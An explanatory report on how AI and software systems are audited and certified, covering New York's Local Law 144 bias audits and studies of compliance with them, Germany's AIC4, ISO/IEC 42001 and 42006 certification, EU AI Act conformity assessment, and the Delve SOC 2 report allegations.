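In late 2021, New York City became the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software, under Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) proposed rules in September 2022 and revised them that December, according to DCWP (2023). The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

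The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool in hiring or promotion for jobs in the city. It does not apply to the vendors that build most of these tools, largely because many are outside the city's jurisdiction. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. As a result, one employer may need an audit while another using the same software does not.

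**The calculation.** The auditor has to compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Suppose that a tool screens 1,000 applicants for interviews:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 125 | 50 | 40% | 0.80 |
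| Black women | 160 | 56 | 35% | 0.70 |
| Native American women | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.40 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for Black women it is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70. The ratio for women as a whole is 0.86, which understates the gap for Black women. The auditor may leave out the ratio for Native American women because they make up less than 2 percent of the data. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

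The auditor can be anyone who has no financial interest in the employer or vendor and did not help build or use the tool. Auditors need no licence or accreditation, and the employer may choose and pay them.

The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website, including the selection rates and impact ratios, and must tell applicants that it uses the tool. It does not have to send the audit to the city, which keeps no central collection of audits.

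The law sets no minimum impact ratio. The employer in this example must publish the 0.70 but may keep using the tool. The audit does not cover age or disability, or whether the tool identifies good employees. The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

Even the arithmetic can mislead, because employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's own example seems to merge data from different jobs and employers. Suppose that one tool screens applicants for two jobs:

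| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Software | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 160 of 500 (32%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | 1.00 |

The tool selects women less often than men for each job, but women have the higher selection rate when the jobs are pooled, because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. An auditor could follow the city's example exactly and report no disadvantage for women.

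### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

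These figures do not give a violation rate, because nobody outside a company can tell whether the law applies to it. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool does not "substantially assist" its decisions, might be ignoring the law, or might have put the audit where the students could not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

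The published results were nearly all favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors told the researchers' colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then removed it before the students began their search.

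Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, up to a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year according to Wright and colleagues. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help federal regulators or rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client that breaking the city's law carries less financial risk than complying with it.

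Suppose that 100 employers use covered tools and all commission honest audits. Forty get bad results and keep them private. The other 60 get good results, but only 20 publish them. Eighty employers are breaking the law by not publishing, but the public sees only 20 audits, all favourable. The public would see the same thing if only 20 employers used covered tools and all complied. A small number of published audits is therefore consistent with either widespread violation or very little, and good published results are weak evidence about the tools whose results remain private.

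More audits appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. That is still few for a city with many thousands of employers, although it is not known how many of them should have published an audit.

### How the auditors worked

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), draws on interviews with 16 people involved in these audits, including auditors and lawyers. Most supported the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One called it "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but has to be made before the others.

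Getting data was a major obstacle for auditors. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the data and has no obligation to the auditor. Some vendors worried about revealing how their systems worked, and some auditors ran into confidentiality agreements between vendor and employer. One auditor said some clients also handed over little data at first and gave full access only after early results showed a problem.

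Some employers had never recorded applicants' race or sex. The rules forbid auditors to guess, but interviewees said that guessing continued, often from people's names. One client without data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. An impact ratio based on that assumption is not a reliable measure of the tool's bias.

The rules also say little about which records to include, and a fixed formula makes an audit strict only if someone also controls the data that go into it. One auditor told the researchers that anyone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor added that they would never do this, and the study does not show how often others did.

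Interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some only calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others also advised clients on reducing bias. One argued that working closely with clients on their data allowed a better audit. Others thought that giving advice was incompatible with auditing, and two of them rejected the title of auditor for that reason. These two helped clients prepare for audits and also sold broader consulting on responsible AI, which they found more lucrative. Some employers had another department do the audit and considered that independent.

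Auditors had begun to fill the gaps themselves. One told the researchers that it followed ISAE 3000, and Lam and colleagues (2024) proposed criteria for these audits in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. No auditor had to use either. The tests the law does require are simple enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their company, Eticas.ai, built to do this. They too list data reliability as an unsolved problem.

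Industry had helped to keep the law's reach narrow. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Campaign groups wanted the city to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted the city to keep the words, and it did. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the campaigners' side, but the replies to the Cornell survey suggest the campaigners' fear was reasonable.

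### The Comptroller checks the city's work

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but applicants who don't know that an employer uses such a tool are unlikely to complain about it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached DCWP.

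DCWP had also reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. A similar independent re-check exposed lenient pollution auditors in Gujarat, but this one exposed weak checking by the regulator. The 17 were not proven violations, but a few close calls cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. DCWP had not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office, and it agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

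Enforcement may now become stricter under the same law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities. Law firms gain clients by warning of tougher enforcement, so fines or published findings against employers would be better evidence of a change.

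### Germany's AIC4

Before New York prescribed a statistic and let almost anyone calculate it, Germany had tried nearly the opposite approach. In February 2021 its Federal Office for Information Security published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for cloud-based AI services. An accountant examines the provider under ISAE 3000 and issues a Type 1 or Type 2 report. AIC4 builds on C5, the office's earlier catalogue for cloud security, so the AI criteria supplement an examination of ordinary security controls.

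The criteria cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. They mostly describe what the provider must do and let it set its own targets. For bias, the provider must assess how its service treats different groups and act if it finds a problem, but the catalogue sets no threshold like the four-fifths rule. Two translation services could both get clean reports even if one tolerated far more errors with women's names than the other. A customer would have to read the reports to learn each provider's targets.

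AIC4 extended to AI the kind of report that customers already knew from cloud security, with an examiner bound by professional rules. It seems to have spread very little, though nobody publishes a count of AIC4 reports. German public bodies ask cloud providers for C5 reports, and since 2024 German law has required them for cloud services that handle patients' data. A likely reason for AIC4's limited spread is that no comparable buyer or law required it.

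### Research on auditors, and a prototype

The difficulties that New York's auditors described also arose outside hiring. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had already identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithmic audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They found that auditors had few agreed standards to measure a system against, and that outside auditors often could not get the information they needed.

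Their recommendations included compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and some form of evaluation or accreditation for auditors. They also wanted the people most likely to be harmed by a system to take part in its audit. Local Law 144 made audits and publication compulsory, but it did not require auditors to be accredited or give applicants a role.

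Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to supply the missing audit method. Their assessor interviews everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after release, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each stage gets separate grades for the team's process and its results. Organisations that do not give the assessor enough access get the lowest overall rating, so they cannot improve their result by refusing access.

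The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One labelled business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four employees. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing, and they interviewed seven people there. The interviews revealed problems that testing the software alone would probably have missed. At the company, managers had pushed for the document tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, and its designer described "building something that no one was asking for".

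They also presented the framework to six experts in AI assurance and governance, who generally found it comprehensive and easy to learn. But one thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI, and three warned that assessments might contain errors, for example because assessors might judge the same thing differently. Another doubted that any organisation they had worked with would submit to an outside assessment.

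Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these are early tests. They did not collect data, performance results or documents from either system, so the pilots tested the interviews much more than the grading of results. Members of the research team carried out both pilots, and nobody compared the grades of two independent assessors, so nobody has yet shown that the criteria give results as consistent as ISAE 3000 requires. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the research centre that helped to fund the work.

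The framework is also loose about independence. It counts assessors as third parties if they are outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify. Two of the experts wanted assessors to have a continuing partnership with the organisation and help it improve. That might well produce better systems, but assessors would then be evaluating the results of their own advice, which gives them a reason to judge it favourably.

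## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the EU AI Act, 2021–2026

New York's auditors had a formula for bias but no agreed standard for the rest of their work. The European Union and ISO were developing broader requirements in the same years. In 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which requires companies to show that their high-risk AI systems meet its requirements before selling them in the European Union. In December 2023 ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission, published ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for how an organisation manages AI. Companies already hold certificates for the ISO standard, but the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

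### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI can seek a certificate, whatever its size or industry, according to *ISO 42001 explained*, a guide from the German certifier DQS. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants' CVs first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It writes an AI policy, sets objectives and names the people responsible. It then assesses the software's risks and possible effects on individuals and society, such as unfair rejections. As under ISO/IEC 27001, it records its choice of controls in a statement of applicability. After that, it has to monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

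The company largely sets its own targets. Suppose it decides to review selection rates every quarter, and the March review finds that the software selects women at 70 percent of the rate for men. Managers discuss the result, decide to keep selling the software while engineers retrain it, and set a date to check it again. An auditor could find this process acceptable. Local Law 144 would at least have required an employer in New York whose audit showed the same ratio to publish it.

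### How the certification audit runs

An older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, governs audits of every kind of management system. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether the company does what the documents describe. At the CV company, the auditor might ask for the last four quarterly reviews and interview the engineer who retrained the model. The company must deal with any requirement it fails to meet. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.

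Like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is valid for three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year and a recertification audit to renew it. DQS's *ISO 42001 certification* gives four to nine months as the usual time from first inquiry to certificate.

In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering four of its AI services, including Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A year later, AWS reported that it had completed its first surveillance audit "with no findings", meaning that the auditor found no fault with how Amazon manages these services. A hospital could not learn from this result how often Transcribe transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, because the standard does not require the auditor to measure that.

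Amazon could also replace the model behind Transcribe and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its own process for replacing models.

Sensiba, an American accounting firm that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, writes that the standard "does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards actually work". Sensiba had a reason to point out this gap, because it was announcing a technical audit of AI agents, but the gap is also a limit of a product it still sells.

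### Rules for the certifiers

For 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, there was no standard specifically for organizations that certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applied to them, but it was not written for AI. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for these certifiers (ISO, 2025).

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which issued the British edition, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI said hundreds of British firms were offering AI assurance, according to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard*. AI developers provided many of these services themselves, which raised doubts about independence. BSI also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so it benefits from rules that cheaper competitors may struggle to meet. Its concern was still reasonable, because New York had let almost anyone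 with no stake in a tool audit it, and those auditors disagreed about what their job was.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing other management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the client's management system that failed.

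An audit team leader should have trained under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people can have existed in 2025, so experience of three ISO/IEC 27001 audits counts instead for up to two years after 2025. Some early certificates may therefore come from teams whose leaders know far more about information security than about AI.

The impartiality rules are stricter than New York's, although the client still chooses and pays the certifier. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work to another firm. An auditor may point out room for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution.

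A binding annex governs audit time, and a second annex gives examples of the calculation. Accreditors can easily check hours, so if the annex requires ten days for a client, a certifier that sells a five-day audit risks its accreditation. It can still undercut competitors by charging less per day. The requirement helps keep price competition from shortening audits, but an auditor could still spend all ten days reading policies.

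The rules on access give the client more leeway. Before the audit, the certifier asks which information the client cannot show because it is confidential, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do the audit without this information, and its fee gives it a reason to decide that it can. If it decides that it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access.

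ISO/IEC 42006 adds two items to the text of a certificate: the version of the statement of applicability, so that a careful customer knows which document to request, and a notice that the certificate does not authorise the company to label its products. The standard does not add a note of what the client withheld.

### Unaccredited certificates and missing numbers

ISO/IEC 42006 matters mainly to certifiers that want accreditation. It is voluntary, so unaccredited firms can still sell certificates that name ISO/IEC 42001. At first, no accredited certificates were available. According to Sensiba, the American accreditor ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, nine months after the standard was published. In Britain, BSI became the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for it only in November 2025 (BSI, 2025).

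The number of unaccredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in use is unknown. ISO's annual survey would miss them because it counts only certificates from accredited certifiers, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021). The survey does not give a figure for accredited ones either. GlobalSTD's summary of the results, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), lists certificate counts for 16 standards, including 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, but has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001.

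The number of accredited certifiers is growing, though the evidence is their own announcements rather than a full count. ANAB accredited Sensiba in May 2025, and the testing company DEKRA (2025) followed that November. BSI (2026), which already held accreditation from the British and Dutch accreditors, added ANAB's in March 2026. Italy's Accredia accredited Bureau Veritas in July 2026. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that Aprio, another American accounting firm, has entered the market.

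Certifiers often sell several audits to one client. DQS advertises combined audits for AI, information security, privacy and quality, which avoid repeating the same checks. However, a certifier that refuses a client the AI certificate could lose the fees for all four audits. In terms of the earlier worked example, combined audits increase both the profit from each client and the gain from leniency.

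Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) says that customers, regulators and investors, among others, expect companies to show that they govern AI responsibly. Bureau Veritas sells the certificates, so this is weak evidence of what those groups expect. The AI Act does not require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Much of the demand probably comes from corporate customers checking their suppliers, as it does for SOC 2.

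### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

Among the AI systems it permits, the AI Act sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Annex III of the Act lists these uses. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, can also be high-risk.

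Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a "conformity assessment" to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. For some systems, this involves a "notified body", an outside assessor that a national authority has designated for the purpose. The text of the law, reproduced by Springlex (2024), and the summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43* give these routes:

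| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice | The provider |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied recognised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, where such standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied | A notified body |
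| AI in regulated products | Whoever the safety law for that product requires |

The company with the CV-ranking software therefore needs no outside examiner. As Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out, the company verifies its own quality management system and checks its technical documentation against the law. It also checks that it developed the software as the documentation describes.

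Under the other procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality system and the technical documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance. The body gets access to the data used to train and test the AI system. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it can run its own, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the model. This is much closer to a technical audit than anything ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

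A provider may choose any notified body, unless its biometric system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, in which case a public authority acts as the notified body. This freedom to choose resembles the Common Criteria, under which vendors could look in other countries for a lenient laboratory. It is too early to know whether notified bodies will compete in the same way, because no provider has yet had to use one for this purpose.

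The word "requires" in the table needs qualifying for AI in products, which counts as high-risk only if the product's safety law calls for a third-party assessment. Some of these laws still let a manufacturer follow recognised standards instead of going to a notified body. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they put high-risk AI in the product.

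### Late standards and later deadlines

The Act's requirements are general, so companies need technical standards to know how to meet them. A "harmonised standard" is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities initially assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

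The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard, with the rest still in development.

That standard, EN 18286, became usable for the presumption on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the provider's quality management system, which is the subject of one article of the law, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". As with ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard came first, so the provider of the CV software can now show in a recognised way that it has testing procedures, but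 there is still no harmonised standard for how accurate or robust the software should be.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the ISO standard did not fully match the Act. A company that has already adopted the standard need not start again, because BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) maps the Act's obligations to an existing ISO/IEC 42001 system.

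Better standards will mean fewer compulsory outside checks for biometric systems. If the rules applied today, a company selling face recognition would have to use a notified body, because the standards for the system itself do not exist. Once they do, a company that applies them in full can assess its own product, even though the criteria will have become stricter on paper.

The late standards also delayed the law. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first of the old deadlines.

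The amendment clarifies that if a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company that launches its CV software in November 2027 could still sell it to new employers in 2029, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must complete the assessment first. The limit on design changes will make the exemption less useful for software that changes often, but it also gives companies a reason to put off improvements.

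The amendment extends a simplified version of the quality-system requirement from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. It moves machinery out of the Act's procedure and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI meant only for convenience or efficiency generally does not count unless its failure would endanger people or property.

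Critics disagree about whether the changes make the Act laxer. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has only postponed the burden. But the delayed requirements protect nobody until they apply, and a system that enters the market before then may stay there unassessed for years.

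The process of writing the standards has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make it more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters because the committees writing the standards in effect decide how hard an assessment will be to pass. Anderson complained that vendors had captured the writing of protection profiles under the Common Criteria, and outsiders cannot check whether the same is happening here if they cannot see who proposed what.

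### The routes compared

| Component | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU self-assessment | EU notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Requirements for managing AI, with targets the company sets | Legal requirements for the system, mostly without finished standards | The same legal requirements |
| Scope | The activities the company includes | One high-risk system and the provider's quality system | The same |
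| Access | Records and staff, though the client may withhold code and data if the certifier agrees | Complete, but only for the provider | Documentation and data, and the model if nothing else suffices |
| Testing | Interviews and samples of records | The provider's own tests | The provider's tests, and the body's own where those fall short |
| Independence | The client chooses and pays a certifier that may not advise it | None | The provider usually chooses the body |
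| Disclosure | A certificate stating its scope | A signed declaration and, for most Annex III systems, an entry in a public database | A certificate as well |
| Oversight of the auditor | A national accreditor | Authorities may inspect the provider later | The national authority that designated the body |

On paper, assessment by a notified body is the most rigorous of the three on criteria, access and testing, but it will apply to the fewest systems. The CV company can hire an outside auditor to check how it manages AI, and it must check its software internally. Even after both, no outsider will have examined whether the software treats applicants fairly.

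How strict self-assessment is will depend on the national authorities that can inspect providers afterwards. New York gives reason for doubt, since its regulator missed most of the potential problems that the Comptroller's staff found in the same audits. The EU's national authorities have wider powers, but some countries were late in setting theirs up.

### Do management-system certificates reward paperwork?

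Anderson's objection to ISO/IEC 27001, that auditors have to rely on what the firm tells them, applies at least as strongly to ISO/IEC 42001. A company that wants the certificate as cheaply as possible will put its effort into documents, because the auditor looks at those. It could buy a set of policies and hold the required meetings without making its software any safer.

Certifiers reply that management systems prepare companies for more technical checks. Sensiba, which has a commercial interest in selling both ISO/IEC 42001 certification and its own technical audit of agents, writes that certified companies have a head start on the audit because the two overlap on governance and data security. It gives no figures for the time saved.

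The reply is plausible because investigating a failure requires good records. To find out why an AI agent issued improper refunds in June, for example, a laboratory needs to know which version of the model was running, which tools the agent could use, who approved the last change and what customers had complained about. A company with a working management system should have those records. Without them, even skilled laboratory staff may be unable to recreate the system that failed. The EU's procedure also has notified bodies examine both the quality system and the technical documentation, because neither is enough alone.

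But records help a tester only if someone commissions a test, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require one. If a customer accepts the certificate as proof that a product is safe, the company loses its main reason to pay for a test. A fair way to check the certifiers' argument would be to run the same technical tests on certified and uncertified companies of similar size, then compare the results and how long the tests took. If certified companies did no better and their tests took just as long, it would be hard to rebut the criticism that certification is just paperwork.

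ISO/IEC 42006 allows a scheme that certifies AI products to count an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate towards its own requirements, so that a company does not go through the same examination twice. The scheme's operator still has to write the tests for the product.

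## Cheap SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations, 2018–2026

Corporate customers were asking software start-ups for SOC 2 reports years before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, and they now ask AI start-ups for them too. Dozens of software companies offer to help start-ups get a report faster and more cheaply. In March 2026 an anonymous former customer of one of these companies, Delve, alleged that its clients' draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence. Delve denies producing fake reports. The leaked drafts let outsiders compare hundreds of SOC 2 reports, which providers normally share only with their customers.

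### A condition of sale

No general law requires a software company to obtain a SOC 2 report. Many companies want one because a contract with a business partner requires it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026). *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, by the accounting firm Boulay, describes the same pressure from partners to comply with SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and Microsoft's supplier programme.

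Prospective customers often ask for a SOC 2 report in the middle of a sale. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Scytale, a compliance-software company, put up billboards and hired a truck with an LED screen for New York's technology week in June 2026. Its message to AI start-ups was that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it. The campaign doesn't show how many sales start-ups lose this way, but Scytale evidently expected founders to recognise the problem.

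A founder in that position mainly wants the report soon. The period covered by a Type 2 report was often three months for Delve's customers, and a company has to prepare before that period starts. If a $200,000 contract depends on the report, an auditor who wants weaknesses fixed first may cost the start-up far more than the audit fee.

Software vendors advertise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, although accountants never use that term in a SOC 2 examination, which ends in an opinion. Providers similarly used to call themselves "SAS 70 certified".

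### What compliance software changed

Before compliance platforms existed, a company preparing for an examination might send its auditor dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. A platform connects to the company's cloud services and other systems, collects evidence automatically and puts it in a dashboard that the auditor can open. It can also reuse one piece of evidence for several standards.

This can make testing stricter. In the earlier example of departing employees' accounts, a random sample of 25 could miss all three accounts that had stayed open too long. Software that compares the personnel list with the account records can check all 60 at almost no extra cost, and would find all three if both sets of records are complete.

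The software is much less useful for controls that leave no trace in a computer system. It cannot detect whether directors met to discuss security or whether managers thought seriously about the company's risks. For these controls, a platform typically offers a template, such as draft minutes for a board meeting. The template saves time when the board meets, but a company can also date and submit minutes for a meeting that never happened, and an auditor who reads only the minutes will not be able to tell.

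Prices fell as well, though the available figures are mostly anecdotal. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, the anonymous article that made the allegations, gives one customer's account of negotiating with the company. Delve offered SOC 2 for $15,000, then $13,000, then $6,000 when the customer threatened to go to a competitor. The final price also included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid only $30 an hour and left nothing for the software or either audit. DeepDelver says the customer received an automated vulnerability scan instead of the penetration test.

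Sean Linton, an audit partner who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that mid-sized accounting firms face "intense fee pressures". He and the other accountants in the article work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, but they acknowledged that the software makes examinations more efficient. They complained that speed and price lead auditors to skip work.

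### Referrals from software vendors

Most software vendors are not accounting firms, so they cannot sign a SOC 2 report. Some have built networks of firms that can, often small and sometimes with overseas operations. When a customer buys the software, the vendor recommends an auditor or includes the audit in the price.

The provider still formally chooses the auditor, but the vendor decides which auditors most of its customers will consider. Suppose a small audit firm examines 200 companies a year referred by one vendor and earns $1,000 in profit on each. If the firm qualifies its opinion on one company and that company leaves, the firm loses $1,000 a year. If the vendor has promised its customers an easy audit and responds by recommending a different auditor, the firm loses $200,000 a year. An auditor that depends on a vendor for referrals therefore has much more to lose from one strict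 report than it would in an ordinary engagement.

Linton warned that people could question an auditor's independence if the auditor accepts unrealistic deadlines or the vendor promises favourable outcomes. He also said that under the profession's ethics code, an accountant who endorses a vendor's false claims, even by staying silent, can be liable for them. According to DeepDelver, Delve told customers that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. If so, auditors in Delve's network knew, or could easily have found out, what result customers had been led to expect.

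A vendor has reason to pick the most lenient auditor that buyers will still believe, as in Lerner and Tirole's model of certifiers. It could also use its influence to demand better audits, since bad ones might damage its reputation. Buyers examine some companies more closely than others, so a vendor may want different auditors for different clients. DeepDelver alleges that Delve brought in more reputable auditors when a client complained or was prominent. Lovable, a well-known AI coding company, had a report from Prescient Assurance, and the tests and conclusions in it did appear to be specific to Lovable.

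Other companies combine the software and the audit. Thoropass, which started in New York in 2019, has its own accounting practice and assigns an auditor on the first day. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, repeats customers' reports of audits finishing up to 60 percent faster. Early contact can save time because the client learns what evidence the auditor will accept before collecting it. However, when the same business sells a client both the software for managing its controls and the audit of those controls, the auditor's colleagues have an interest in the result. Thoropass's accounting practice undergoes peer review, but a buyer should still ask how it keeps audits separate from the software business.

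### The leaked drafts

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They advertised it as an AI product that could cut compliance work from months to days. In 2025 it raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, and it says it has more than 1,700 customers.

In late December 2025, an unknown sender emailed hundreds of those customers to say that a Delve spreadsheet with links to confidential draft reports had been publicly accessible. In March 2026, a former customer who had compared notes with others published the article and a link to the files under the name DeepDelver.

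DeepDelver counted 575 text files, made up of 81 forms for ISO/IEC 27001 and 494 drafts of SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of the drafts, and a sentence with the same grammatical mistake appeared in 492. There were fewer companies than files, because some files came from test entries with strings such as "sdf" for the company's name, and at least one company had more than one draft.

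Two start-ups that rent servers from the same cloud firm and choose the same controls might reasonably describe them in the same words, and an auditor might test both in the same way, so similar wording alone does not show that an auditor did no work. It is harder to explain why all 259 Type 2 drafts stated that the auditor could not test whether the company deleted a departing customer's data, because no customer had left during the period. If each company had just a one-in-20 chance of losing a customer in that time, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about two in a million. This calculation assumes that each draft covers a different company and that the companies are independent, but no plausible correction makes the pattern look like the result of separate audits.

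The same 259 drafts contained identical results for three other controls. Each draft listed a control on cybersecurity insurance as untestable because no security incidents had occurred. An auditor can test that control without an incident by asking to see the company's insurance policy.

DeepDelver's most serious claim is that some clients' draft reports already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's opinion before those clients had supplied a signature, a description of their company or a network diagram. An auditor cannot honestly reach an opinion on a system that nobody has yet described. But an auditor can prepare standard wording in advance, intending to change it if the evidence requires. Whether these drafts were templates of that kind depends on what the auditors did next.

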